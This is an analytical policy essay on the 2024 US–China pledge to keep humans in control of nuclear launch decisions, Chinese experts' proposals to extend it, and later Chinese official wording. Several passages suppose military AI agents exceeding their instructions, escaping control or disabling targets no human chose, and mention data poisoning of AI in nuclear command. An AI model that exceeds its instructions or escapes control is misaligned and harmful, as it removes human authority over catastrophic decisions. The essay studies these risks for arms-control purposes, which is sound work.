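Xi had more reason than most leaders to agree to human control of nuclear weapons. Only the top leadership can order a Chinese launch, and a machine that launched by itself would take that power away from him. China has also traditionally planned to absorb an attack before retaliating, so it has less need for a system that reacts in seconds. The pledge probably described what China was already doing.

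China gave up little by agreeing to the statement, but that does not explain why it had not agreed in 2023. Lawfare suggested several reasons. The United States had already committed itself to human control, so it would have conceded nothing new in a joint pledge. Chinese officials may also have valued the idea less because a rival proposed it, which psychologists call "reactive devaluation". Finally, the two governments seemed to have held few direct conversations about military AI.

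By November 2024 the two governments had talked more, but the other conditions had barely changed. Washington was still the side asking for the pledge, and it still offered nothing new. Distrust can explain why a pledge that required little of either side took so long, but something else must explain why they eventually agreed.

The lack of a disclosure requirement also does not fully explain why Beijing accepted the statement, because China declined the Seoul blueprint, which was also non-binding and provided for no inspections. Still, the lack of disclosure suited a government that keeps its nuclear command secret, and China would almost certainly have refused a pledge with inspections attached.

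### Narrower wording than Washington had wanted

The wording of the earlier requests better explains why Beijing accepted the statement. Almost every text or proposal China is known to have declined covered more than the decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2023 proposal reportedly covered whole command systems, while the three-country commitment and the Seoul blueprint also covered actions that inform a decision. According to The Washington Times in June 2024, the United States wanted China to commit to keeping humans in the loop for action related to nuclear command and control.

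The Lima sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so it probably would not restrict the new early-warning systems China is building. AI could be useful in those systems, and a promise that also covered "informing" the decision might limit how China could use it there.

Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment offered an explanation of the Seoul refusal that fits this pattern. He told the *South China Morning Post*, in comments reposted in APLN's *Why US-China Rivalry ‘Impedes’ Global Efforts to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, that China was willing to take part in talks but "extremely cautious about making specific commitments", in case they limited its options later. A government with that attitude would turn down the Seoul wording but could accept the Lima wording two months later without changing its policy.

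This explanation has two weaknesses. The American official who made the May appeal spoke mainly about the decision to use nuclear weapons, so Beijing could have answered with a narrow statement of its own at any time. And since neither government has published its drafts, outsiders cannot tell whether Washington offered the shorter wording only at the end or all along. Even so, this explanation accounts for both Beijing's refusals and its acceptance, which cannot both be explained by how little the pledge required of Beijing.

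American accounts have since blurred the difference. *Fears of an AI breakthrough* describes the Lima result as an agreement to keep AI "out of the command and control of nuclear weapons". That is close to what Washington reportedly wanted in 2023 and much broader than what Xi affirmed.

### AI governance instead of arms control

China suspended arms control consultations with the United States in July 2024 because it wanted political relations to improve first. The dispute over Taiwan was no closer to a solution in November, when Xi agreed to the statement in Lima. Beijing therefore seems to have set aside its own condition for arms control, unless Chinese officials did not regard the statement as arms control.

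In June 2024, before the statement, Kurt Campbell, then US deputy secretary of state, said that China was reluctant to discuss anything that might suggest limits on its growing arsenal, but might be willing to talk about other nuclear issues, including AI. In Lima, Sullivan made a similar distinction. He told reporters that arms control is about how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them, while nuclear risk reduction covers "the whole family of practices" for avoiding mistakes and miscalculation.

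The Chinese texts fit this explanation well, since they present the nuclear clause as part of AI governance. Beijing had also accepted statements on AI at meetings hosted by Western governments. China-US Focus, a website on US-China relations, notes that both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain in 2023.

If Beijing treated the pledge as AI governance, that can explain why the July suspension did not block it. But it cannot explain why China declined at the Seoul summit in September, which was also about AI, and then agreed in November. This explanation is also inferred from the texts, since no Chinese official has given it as Beijing's reason.

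### A text without allies or Russia

Zhao offered another explanation for China's refusals in 2023, telling Breaking Defense that Chinese diplomacy was focused on "rivaling and counterbalancing US efforts to set future AI governance standards". Zhao said China also often resisted endorsing "responsible" military practices, arguing that responsibility is a politically charged idea with no objective meaning. By this account, signing the American Political Declaration would have meant joining a US-led initiative. In Lima, Xi and Biden affirmed the principle of human control as equals, without China having to join such an initiative.

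Some of the record supports this. China stayed out of the Political Declaration even after Washington removed the nuclear passage, so that passage cannot have been its only objection. But China signed at Bletchley and probably endorsed the first REAIM declaration at The Hague, which suggests it does not refuse every text promoted by the United States and its allies. The objection to the word "responsible" also fits poorly with China's own language. China had urged a "prudent and responsible" attitude to military AI in its proposals, and its foreign ministry used the same phrase in its overview of the Lima meeting.

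Another advantage of a bilateral statement was that Russia could not block it. The five recognised nuclear powers had issued a joint statement in January 2022, but they could not easily have done the same on AI if Russia opposed the language. The drawback for Beijing was the "daylight" that Sullivan described, since China was agreeing with Washington on something that its closest major partner had resisted. China's willingness to accept that drawback suggests it saw some benefit in the pledge, even if only a better working relationship with the United States.

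### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy claim part of the credit. Since October 2019 they have run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security, in which scholars and former officials meet without representing their governments.

Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua centre's deputy director, described the origins of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue at Brookings' online event *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), two months after the Lima meeting. Brookings approached the centre's chair, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, after a session on AI at a Tsinghua forum in July 2019, and the two institutions held their first round that October. They had completed 11 rounds by the 2025 event. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation funded the dialogue, according to Brookings'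 *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, and the teams met in neutral countries, or online during the pandemic.

Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, said the participants published nothing for the first few years so that people could speak freely. Before the early rounds, each side wrote memos on how AI systems fail, which Meserole thought were among the most useful exercises. A country that believes the other does not understand the dangers has a reason to cut corners on safety and rush its own systems into service. The memos gave both teams evidence that their counterparts understood the problem.

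The teams then worked through imaginary crises. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designed many of them, said even the first set included AI and nuclear use. She wrote the scenarios so that the accident could have happened in either China or the United States. At later meetings, Chinese and American participants played on the same team. Lu Chuanying, one of the Chinese players, recalled that nobody wanted events to get out of control and that almost everyone stressed the need for a human in the loop.

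In August 2024 the two institutions published a glossary of AI terms. Dong Ting, a fellow at the Tsinghua centre who worked on it, said the group discussed "meaningful human control" to map how the two countries understood the phrase, not just to find one definition. This may be one reason the experts could agree on human control in principle while the official text left it undefined.

Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who led the American delegation, told the event that the two sides had agreed in the dialogue, among other things, to keep humans in control of launch decisions, and that the presidents had then "endorsed this principle". Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* goes further and claims that five years of the dialogue laid the groundwork for the Lima decision.

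The claim is plausible, but there is little evidence for it, mostly from people who ran or funded the talks. Three governments had officially committed to the principle in 2022, so Chinese diplomats did not need scholars to introduce it. The experts' agreement did not prevent the refusals either, and China turned down the Seoul blueprint only weeks after the glossary appeared. Sullivan, who negotiated the statement, calls Track II talks "valuable" but does not credit them with the result.

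R. David Edelman, an American participant, made a more modest claim for such talks on Brookings' podcast, saying that they let people explore where policies might overlap while governments keep "total deniability". Xiao likewise said that scholars should do the preparatory work while governments are not ready to discuss a subject directly. On this view, the dialogue gave Beijing a group of Chinese experts who had already discussed the idea with Americans and found it harmless, which would have made agreement easier once Xi wanted it.

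Such preparation can achieve little by itself. Jiang (2026) recalls that in an earlier unofficial effort, Chinese and American experts warned that cyberattacks could become entangled with nuclear forces, but that their points were "not reflected" in the two countries' policies. Xiao also admitted that political tension had limited what the AI dialogue could do, and that each new round of sanctions made the dialogue harder.

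### Fear of machine error

The participants may have agreed partly because each side feared that the other might launch by mistake. Brookings' article on unchecked AI illustrates this danger with Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983. Soviet leaders feared that the exercise was cover for a real attack and readied nuclear weapons. American intelligence noticed, but a US Air Force general, Leonard Perroots, advised against responding in kind. The article argues that software trained on the doctrine of the time would probably have recommended at least a nuclear alert.

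Campbell said in June 2024 that both countries understood "on some level" the problems AI raises for nuclear command. Lu expressed the same concern from the Chinese side, saying that AI gives commanders better information faster but creates uncertainty that could lead to escalation.

This can be consistent with the Chinese delegation's dismissal of talk of runaway AI in Geneva, because people who doubt that AI will soon surpass humans can still fear its mistakes. Lu does not think that current methods will lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human thinking in every area. Someone who holds that view has more reason to worry that an AI will misread a radar screen than that it will seize control.

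Fear of error probably made the principle easy for Beijing to agree with, but officials seem to have given more weight to keeping their options open. Many of the errors that worry specialists begin in warning and analysis, which the wider American formula covers and the Lima sentence does not. If Beijing's main aim had been to prevent such errors, it could have asked for the wider formula. It could also have emphasized the pledge afterwards, but it left the pledge out of the nuclear section of its 2025 white paper.

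### The last meeting before Trump

The Lima meeting was Biden's last with Xi as president. Trump had won the US election 11 days earlier, and both governments presented the meeting as part of the handover. Three days beforehand, the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2024) called the meeting "an opportunity to ensure a smooth transition". Dawn's *Biden, Xi agree to ‘no AI control over nuclear weapons’* (2024) reports that Xi told Biden China was ready to work with the new administration. The US Institute of Peace, a research body funded by Congress, thought that Xi may have listed China's red lines partly for the incoming administration (USIP).

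Beijing might therefore have accepted the nuclear sentence to show Trump that China could reach agreements with Washington, or to leave relations in better order before a dispute over tariffs. The timing fits this explanation, but a government that wanted to send Trump a signal would presumably have made it visible. Beijing put the pledge near the end of its main readout, and most of the state press ignored it. If Xi had a message for Trump, it was more likely to be the red lines.

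Beijing does not seem to have traded the pledge for an American concession either, since no account of the meeting mentions such a trade. Xi complained in his opening remarks about American limits on technology exports, according to The Public's Radio, but Biden defended those limits, and Sullivan said he would urge the next administration to keep them.

The date has a simpler explanation. A leaders' consensus normally needs a meeting of leaders, and an official in Seoul or a defence ministry spokesperson could not have created one. Biden and Xi had not met in person since Woodside a year before, so if the negotiators settled the wording during 2024, the Lima summit was the first chance for the presidents to announce it in person. It was also the last, since Sullivan had no assurance that Trump's team would continue the talks. That gave both sides a deadline, though it mattered more to the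 Americans, who wanted to preserve what Biden had achieved. The Lowy Institute found that the nuclear sentence was the only notable development in the American readout, which otherwise largely repeated the previous year's.

The statement probably came when it did because the two governments had agreed, over a year of talks, on wording narrow enough for Beijing, and the presidents adopted it at the first meeting available. The U.S. election may have encouraged them to finish, but nothing in the record shows that it changed China's position.

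### Whether China gave anything up

Sceptics can make a strong case that Beijing conceded nothing. China kept a command system that already depended on human orders, accepted no inspections and stayed free to use AI in warning and planning. Even Sullivan acknowledges that it would be hard to find a reasonable person who wanted to hand nuclear weapons over to AI. Scott Nover writes in *China says no to AI-powered nukes* that Biden "walked away with a big victory", which seems generous if China only promised not to do something it had no known plans to do.

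Sullivan answers that with the Chinese government "there is no such thing as low-hanging fruit". Beijing's refusals partly support him, because a government that saw no downside to the pledge would have had little reason to hold out for a year. But the downside may have been entirely political, since agreeing meant accepting an American idea, and doing so without Russia. The refusals do not show that the Chinese military lost any capability it wanted.

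Others saw value in the statement, even if it was an easy promise to make. Chatham House argues that it eased concern that major nuclear powers might automate launch decisions, and showed that they could agree on the subject. Mennesson and Harjani write that it established that the combination of AI and nuclear weapons was important to global strategic stability. In the 2026 newspaper article, Sullivan called it "a breaking of the seal", after which the two countries could do more together on AI.

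The pledge could also become harder to keep. Schneider argued at the Brookings event that whether AI has reached human-level intelligence matters less than whether leaders believe it has, because that belief determines what they are willing to delegate. In 2024 Chinese leaders had little reason to trust a machine with a launch decision, so it was easy for Xi to rule it out. A future leader who thought software would judge an attack better than a frightened general might find the pledge inconvenient.

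The same leader could abandon the promise easily, however. It is a weak restraint, but it did not exist before Lima.

The promised follow-up was slow. Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the AI dialogue, but that they "didn't seem particularly interested in it". By May 2026 the administration was exploring a new channel with Beijing, mainly because of fears of AI-enabled cyberattacks. *Fears of an AI breakthrough* cites two industry sources who said company insiders were advising the administration to seek narrow deals on particular risks, modeled on the nuclear pledge.

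## Chinese experts' proposals for building on the statement

While industry insiders urged the Trump administration to copy the nuclear pledge in other fields, several Chinese scholars proposed ways to build on the pledge itself. Sun Chenghao and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University and Cai Cuihong of Fudan University published articles around the time of Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. Jiang Tianjiao, also of Fudan, made eight recommendations the same month and contributed to a US–Chinese paper in September. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article summarising the views of Sun, Xiao and Cai, notes that such views are not official policy but "help shape the domestic debate".

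The four differ on how soon the two governments should take up military questions, and on how much each country would have to reveal.

### Sun: more countries, more weapons, more detail

Sun wants China and the United States to expand and deepen the Lima principle. To expand it, they would encourage other nuclear powers, such as Britain, France and Russia, to adopt it, and would jointly promote statements on it at the United Nations. Separately, they would extend it beyond nuclear weapons to "other strategic systems with high deterrence potential".

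Britain and France should be easy to persuade, because they made a similar commitment with the United States in 2022. But that commitment is broader than the Lima sentence, since it also covers actions that inform and carry out a nuclear decision. If they replaced it with the Lima wording, more states would support the Lima principle, but Britain and France would be committed to less than they are now. Russia's agreement would matter more, but Sullivan says that Moscow has opposed such language in multilateral bodies, and Sun does not explain how to persuade it.

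Jiang is less hopeful about the multilateral route. He thinks a UN resolution or a statement by the five recognised nuclear powers would be politically significant but would face "geopolitical challenges". He would rather have China talk to Pakistan and the United States talk to India, and possibly to Israel and North Korea, with training and technical support on offer. These countries are outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Jiang thinks they may run a greater risk of losing control. The 2025 missile strikes on Pakistan support his view, because a government with less than a minute to identify an incoming missile has more reason to rely on software than any of the three countries Sun names.

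Sun does not say which other strategic systems the principle should cover, and suggests that unofficial talks start by working out a definition. Candidates might include long-range conventional missiles, anti-satellite weapons and cyberweapons that can shut down a power grid. Covering conventional missiles would help with China's DF-26, because a person would have to decide to fire it whichever warhead it carried. It would also restrict both militaries far more than the Lima statement did, because neither was known to want an automatic nuclear launch, but both want more autonomy in conventional weapons.

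Sun proposes that the two countries deepen the principle by assessing the risks of nuclear systems step by step before they agree on red lines. Qi Haotian of Peking University gives a reason for this approach in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Qi argues that AI is embedded at many points in a large system of people and machines, so who controls "the button" is not the hardest problem.

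Sun gives no worked example, but the method could be applied to the assessment of an apparent attack. Experts would first ask what the AI does, such as estimating the chance that a radar track is a missile. They would then ask how it could go wrong, who would notice and how quickly, and what a leader would do if nobody noticed. They might conclude that a leader should never order a launch on the evidence of a single AI system. An agreement that included this red line would adopt part of the middle reading of "human control".

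Honest answers would also reveal how each country's warning system works, and Sun accepts that mutual transparency about nuclear weapons will be difficult in the near term. The experts could avoid this problem by analysing an imaginary country, much as the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue used imaginary crises. They could then agree on red lines without disclosing secrets, but neither side would learn how closely the other's real system resembled the imaginary one.

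This plan is in some tension with Sun's advice on timing. Sun wants the two governments to consolidate the principles they already share before opening substantive military talks, and meanwhile to do more on civilian problems such as terrorist misuse of AI and deepfakes. Yet a step-by-step study of nuclear weapon systems is about as substantive as military talks get. Sun's answer seems to be to leave the early work to scholars and retired officers, whose conclusions could support official talks later. If so, the governments might not get past the general principle for years.

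### Cai: conditions for any agreement

In *Shared safety responsibility*, a *China Daily* article, Cai (2026) focuses less on nuclear weapons than on the terms on which China should discuss AI at all. She sets three conditions.

The first is reciprocity. Cai would welcome exchanges on testing methods, a shared vocabulary for risk and compatible formats for evaluating AI models. But she says China cannot treat one country's test results as an international standard. She also warns against using safety tests as an excuse for "intrusive audits" of how a country's AI models are built and trained.

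Cai also wants cooperation to have boundaries. The subjects she considers suitable include "AI-related red lines in nuclear command", cyberattacks, fraud, autonomous systems that escape control, and the protection of critical infrastructure. She does not want governments to use AI security to justify restrictions on civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange.

Cai's last condition is openness. She rejects a "closed club" of technological powers and wants the UN, international standards bodies, BRICS and developing countries to take part. Sun has a similar worry, and denies that US–Chinese cooperation is meant to create a "G2" in which the two countries run the world.

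Cai's concern about rules written in Washington has some basis in what American officials have said. During Trump's visit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States would put "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" into AI models and then "roll those out to the world". The remark appears in *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), an analysis from the Fudan University centre where Cai is deputy director. Cai's article came out during the visit, so she was probably not replying to Bessent.

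The Lima statement easily meets the condition of reciprocity, because both presidents affirmed the same sentence and neither country inspects the other. More detailed nuclear rules would have more difficulty meeting it. If the two countries disclosed equal amounts about their command systems, the exchange would be reciprocal in form, but the country with the smaller force might lose more by it, as Wu has argued about arms control in general. Cai objects to audits of AI companies' models, and China would surely object more strongly to audits of military ones. Her conditions therefore allow red lines in nuclear command but rule out audits, the most direct way to check them.

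### Xiao: small projects first

Xiao expects less from the two governments than Sun does. Xiao, in *Beyond the AI Race*, calls sweeping frameworks for cooperation unrealistic while trust is so low. The danger that most concerns her is that one country will mistake the other's malfunction for an attack, because AI systems act quickly and from the outside a fault can look deliberate. She proposes four narrow projects:

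- technical exchanges on how to evaluate the safety of AI
- joint or parallel exercises about system failures and misinterpretation
- talks on terminology
- ways to communicate about AI incidents when nobody is sure who caused them

Experts in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue have already defined some AI terms. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* contains the American experts' definitions, and Chinese experts wrote a parallel set, so neither team had to adopt the other's. Suppose the Chinese glossary counted a weapon as under human control if people could suspend it, while the American one required a person to approve each attack. Comparing the glossaries would reveal the difference, but governments would have to resolve it.

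"Red line" could use an entry of its own. Sun uses the term for limits on AI that both countries accept. In November 2025, Xiao used it differently in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. Replying to a proposal by Melanie Sisson, a senior fellow at Brookings, Xiao (2025) urged the two countries to mark out sensitive areas in which cooperation is "infeasible", and not to keep enlarging them. A red line in nuclear command would be the result of successful talks in Sun's sense, but would keep nuclear command out of the talks in Xiao's.

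Xiao's proposal is more modest. She calls the Biden–Xi understanding a valuable precedent, which shows that security concerns need not prevent agreement on matters of humanity's survival. But she would begin with less sensitive subjects, such as safety principles and best practices, so nuclear command would come later.

### The September 2026 paper by Sisson and Jiang

In September 2026, about two weeks before Xi was due in Washington, Brookings published *Advancing human control of military AI* by Sisson and Jiang, who both take part in the Brookings dialogue with Tsinghua. The paper presents an American and a Chinese perspective, so neither author necessarily supports everything the other recommends. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), a Reuters report by Eduardo Baptista and Laurie Chen, describes who proposed what.

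Jiang proposed two red lines for nuclear systems: AI should not decide independently to use nuclear weapons, and it should not attack nuclear command systems autonomously. The first repeats the narrow reading of the Lima statement. The second is new because it protects the other country's command system as well as limiting one's own. Jiang also wanted safeguards for energy, finance and healthcare.

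Jiang also called for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries could not use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy. This is more ambitious than parallel glossaries. His May brief suggests what he would put in the definition. In it, he wrote that human control is meant to stop "other people or machines" from making unauthorised decisions, and so to secure the national leadership's "absolute control". The Lima sentence does not specify which humans must be in control, but under Jiang's version, a submarine captain who launched without permission would violate the principle just as a computer would.

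Sisson argued that only humans should be able to initiate an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command system or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or come under someone else's control, and the victim might not be able to tell whether its rival had ordered the attack.

Jiang proposed a dedicated military hotline that would let a government explain that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. He described a case in which one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before anyone understands what happened.

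AsiaOne reported that neither government had publicly endorsed these proposals, but later that month the two governments agreed to set up their own AI dialogue and incident channel. Beijing may have accepted the Lima statement because it could treat the statement as AI governance rather than arms control, although the Department of Arms Control in China's foreign ministry handles both AI and nuclear weapons.

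Jiang's May brief also proposes a ban on uncrewed vehicles that carry nuclear weapons. This goes well beyond the Lima statement, which arguably permits such vehicles as long as a person orders the attack. China and the United States would first promise not to deploy them in hotspots such as the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea, then consult other countries, and eventually discuss a treaty. Russia's work on Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater vehicle, would make a worldwide ban difficult, but it would not prevent China and the United States from making a promise about the waters around Taiwan.

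### What a ban on interfering with nuclear command would require

Between them, Jiang and Sisson have proposed three different rules against interfering with nuclear command:

- Jiang's May rule: neither country attacks the AI systems within the other's nuclear command, whether by hacking them or by "data poisoning", which means corrupting the data that an AI system learns from or uses.
- Jiang's September rule: AI does not attack nuclear command systems autonomously.
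- Sisson's rule: a human initiates any AI-enabled cyberattack on those systems.

An American commander who ordered an AI-assisted attack on the AI in China's nuclear command would break the first rule but apparently neither of the others. This matters to China, which Jiang's brief describes as concerned about the American "left-of-launch" strategy of disabling an enemy's missiles before they fire, partly by using cyber operations to cut off command and control. Washington could keep this strategy under Sisson's rule but would have to give up part of it under Jiang's May rule, which therefore offers China more and would be much harder to negotiate.

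#### Definitions

For Jiang's May rule to work, the two countries would have to agree on what counts as part of a nuclear command network. Jiang acknowledges that the nodes may be widely distributed and include civilian and dual-use systems, and suggests that the two sides explore how to tell them apart. He does not say how. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China has ten military communications satellites and sends nuclear orders through three of them. The two countries could choose between three kinds of rule:

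- China lists the three satellites. The Americans know what to avoid, but also what to attack if they break their promise.
- The rule protects "any satellite that carries nuclear orders", without a list. China reveals nothing, but the Americans have to guess. In a conventional war, a wrong guess could look like the start of a nuclear attack.
- The rule protects all ten. China reveals nothing and nobody has to guess, but the Americans give up the option of jamming seven satellites that Chinese forces would use in a war over Taiwan. China would also have a reason to move more of its ordinary military traffic onto protected satellites.

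Given its views on transparency, Beijing would almost certainly reject the list. The United States would face the same choice about its own satellites.

The word "interference" also needs a definition. Neither government is likely to stop spying on the other's nuclear forces, so a ban could allow reading data and forbid changing or blocking it. But an intruder who can read files can often alter them too, and the defenders may not know which the intruder intends. Such a ban would therefore permit many of the intrusions that would alarm the victim in a crisis.

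Sisson's rule has a different gap. A commander might tell an AI agent to search a rival's military networks and disable whatever it judges important. If the agent then got into a nuclear system and shut it down, a human would have started the operation but not chosen that target. To close the gap, the rule would have to require a person to approve each target.

#### Disclosure

Without a shared list of protected systems, the two countries would have to disclose little. Each would tell the other whom to contact, and might describe the orders it had given its own cyber units. Each could also program its AI agents to avoid the systems that its spies believed to be part of the other's nuclear command. It would keep its list of those systems secret, because the list would show how much its spies knew.

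Neither side could check that the other had done any of this. The victim of a breach would learn of it only by finding the intrusion and tracing it to its source. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, describes the official incident channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes accidental escalation less likely without limiting anyone's forces. A ban on interference would limit what each side may do, but it too would depend on voluntary compliance. Jiang concedes that his recommendations fall "far short of ideal credible and verifiable assurances".

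A ban between two countries would also not cover other states. Su and colleagues at SIPRI point out that AI-enabled conventional weapons could give weaker states, including some without nuclear weapons, new ways to disrupt a stronger rival's assets.

#### A crisis

Qi has written the most detailed Chinese proposal for what an incident channel should carry. He would limit it to establishing whether an anomaly is "real, local, degraded, spoofed, or spreading", and leave the question of blame for later. His template has five items. Suppose that Chinese technicians discover at two in the morning that someone is feeding altered radar data to a warning computer. The two governments might then act as follows:

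1. The technicians disconnect the computer and switch to a separate backup. Jiang recommends such "parallel systems" to avoid a single point of failure.
2. China sends a message with Qi's five items: when the anomaly occurred, which sector it affects, how confident China is about who caused it, any signs of spoofing, and what China has done to contain it. It can write "military communications" and leave out the name of the computer.
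3. American officials check whether any of their units or AI agents were active in Chinese networks. If so, they stop them and reply that the operation was accidental or unauthorised. If they don't know yet, they say that they are investigating.
4. Both sides leave their nuclear forces at the existing level of alert until they know more.

The message would still reveal to the Americans that China had found the intruder, and roughly how long that took. The reply might also be false, since a government that had ordered the attack could call it an accident to gain time. China would therefore need the backup system as well as the hotline.

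Delay may be a bigger problem than deceit. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne, doubts the value of the existing military crisis line because Chinese officials refused American calls during the spy balloon incident of February 2023. She says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has decided how to respond, which "may take days if not longer".

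In her essay for Xiao and colleagues' collection, Dong Ting of the Tsinghua centre uses Cold War history to argue for hotlines. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Americans took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one message from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. The following June, Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a direct link, which they used during the wars of 1967, 1971 and 1973. Dong writes that the link resolved no fundamental dispute but more than once gave leaders a few hours' breathing room.

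Better equipment could shorten delays like those of 1962, but not the kind Freeman describes. A fixed template might help with those, because if Xi approved Qi's five items in advance, a duty officer could fill them in without waiting for a political decision. Neither Qi nor Jiang proposes this, and it would give junior officers more freedom than Freeman thinks they have.

China's nuclear policy also affects how long it can wait for a reply. Jiang cites Chinese experts who believe that no first use eases the time pressure on nuclear command. Adopting a launch-on-warning posture would bring that pressure back.

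### Disagreements and the cost in secrecy

These scholars disagree most over military talks. Jiang wants the two countries to resume dialogue on strategic stability "as soon as possible" and to put human control of nuclear weapons on the agenda. Qi would consider making military AI a core issue in security talks, on a par with nuclear weapons. Sun warns against rushing into such talks, and Xiao would start elsewhere. Sun's advice fits Beijing's 2024 decision to suspend arms control consultations until political relations improved. Jiang is asking Beijing to set that condition aside, because he thinks the risk of an AI-triggered nuclear crisis is too urgent to wait for better relations.

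They also differ in how much secrecy their proposals would cost China:

| Proposal | Supporters | What China would have to reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Reaffirm the Lima principle or invite other countries to adopt it | Sun, Jiang | Nothing new |
| Clarify terminology | Xiao, Cai | How it uses each term |
| Report AI incidents | Xiao, Cai, Jiang, Qi | That something went wrong, and when |
| Share some testing practices | Qi | How it tests some military AI |
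| Agree on a definition of "meaningful human control" | Jiang | Which tasks it reserves for people |
| Assess risks step by step | Sun | Nothing, if experts study an imaginary country; otherwise, how its command system works |
| Ban attacks on AI in nuclear command | Jiang | Nothing, if the rule protects broad classes of equipment; otherwise, which systems carry nuclear orders |
| Ban nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles | Jiang | Nothing, unless the United States asked to inspect the vehicles |

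Most of the proposals that would require little disclosure from China would also place few limits on either country. A glossary or a hotline could prevent a misunderstanding, but both countries could still automate as much as they liked. The two bans are partial exceptions, because they would restrict what each military may do without requiring China to publish anything about its command system. But Washington would have to take Beijing's word that it was obeying them, as it already does with the Lima statement.

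## How official Chinese wording has changed since 2024

In Lima, Beijing pledged human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Chinese officials have mostly used different wording since then. In their main 2025 statements, they called for human control of "relevant weapon systems", and in 2026 Xi called for human control of AI in general. Neither phrase mentions nuclear weapons. Beijing may be backing away from the pledge, but the change could mean very little, because officials may have intended the nuclear wording only for that one meeting.

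### The texts of 2025

China's *中国根据联大第79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件* is a paper on military AI that Beijing sent to the United Nations in 2025, in response to a General Assembly resolution. In it, Beijing calls on states to 确保由人控制相关武器系统, or "ensure that people control the relevant weapon systems". The Lima clause has the same grammatical pattern, 由…控制 ("by … control"), but it is about control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

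In the paper, Beijing also summarises its own record, from the 2021 position paper to the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. The summary does not include the 2024 Lima statement.

The November 2025 white paper on arms control follows the same pattern. Saalman reported that it "returned to a broader formulation" of human control, and the official English text confirms this. In the section on military AI, China's State Council Information Office writes that humans must bear final responsibility and calls for "all relevant weapons systems" to be under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". The section again cites the 2021 and 2023 documents and omits the Lima statement. The section on nuclear arms control lists several older nuclear pledges but also omits the nuclear formula.

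Two passages in the white paper come close to the Lima principle. In the nuclear part, the government promises that units obey the Central Military Commission and that safeguards prevent accidental launches. In the AI part, it wants military AI to "help maintain global strategic stability", wording that hints at nuclear forces, as in the 2021 paper. A reader could conclude from the two passages that China will not let software launch a nuclear weapon, but the government does not say so. It discusses nuclear command and military AI separately and does not link them.

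The words "to prevent unauthorized actions" may also matter, because they suggest that the purpose of human control is to ensure that weapons act only as authorised. If Chinese leaders approved a system that would retaliate automatically if they were dead, and it fired exactly as they had intended, its action would arguably be authorised. The white paper's wording might therefore allow such a system, while the Lima sentence probably would not. There is no sign that the drafters had such a system in mind.

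One argument in the white paper might help explain the omission. The government writes that nuclear-armed states differ so much in their forces, policies and surroundings that "there are no measures to reduce nuclear risks that can be universally applied". It would prefer that the others renounce first use of nuclear weapons. Officials who think this way might hesitate to present human control as a nuclear rule for everyone. But they could still have listed the Lima statement as a bilateral achievement, as they did with the 1998 pledge on targeting.

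### The UN, the NPT conference and REAIM

China's known conduct in multilateral forums is consistent with this. In a speech to the UN in September 2026, Vice-President Han Zheng called for a "people-centered approach" to AI and for developing it "for good". His remarks, reported in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), mention neither weapons nor nuclear decisions.

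China had a more obvious occasion to repeat the formula at the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in spring 2026. Perry World House reports that the conference ended on 22 May without an agreed final document, even though the chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles. China therefore had no joint text in which to accept or refuse the formula. It also appears not to have repeated the formula in its national report, according to the Arms Control Association's survey.

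At NPT meetings, Beijing has preferred to promote no first use. In July 2024, four months before the Lima meeting, it submitted a working paper calling on the nuclear powers to conclude a treaty on mutual no first use, or at least issue a political statement. Chinese diplomats already had a pledge they favoured, and they may have seen human control as a minor addition to it.

China's position on the REAIM summits does not appear to have changed after Lima. In February 2026, Saalman still placed China outside the 2024 blueprint. A possible reason appears in the white paper, where the government objects to "discriminatory and exclusive rules" written by "certain country blocs" and says that such rules cannot replace norms that all countries accept.

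In talks on autonomous weapons under the UN convention on conventional arms, China has asked for more precision than it accepted in Lima. According to Saalman, China stressed in 2024 that a legal instrument is needed to separate acceptable autonomous weapons from unacceptable ones. China has not asked for anything similar on nuclear decisions.

### The 2026 summits in Beijing and Washington

The US–China dialogue on AI lapsed after Biden left office. Analysts at Fudan University write that the second round "was never placed on the agenda" under the new administration. They call the Lima statement a "milestone" and say observers had taken it as a sign that the dialogue could extend into "broader strategic domains".

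China's foreign ministry said on 19 May 2026 that Trump and Xi had held "constructive exchanges on AI" during Trump's visit to Beijing and had agreed to start a dialogue between governments. It added that the two countries should work together on AI's development and governance for the good of human civilisation. The parts of the statement that Fudan University quotes contain nothing about weapons.

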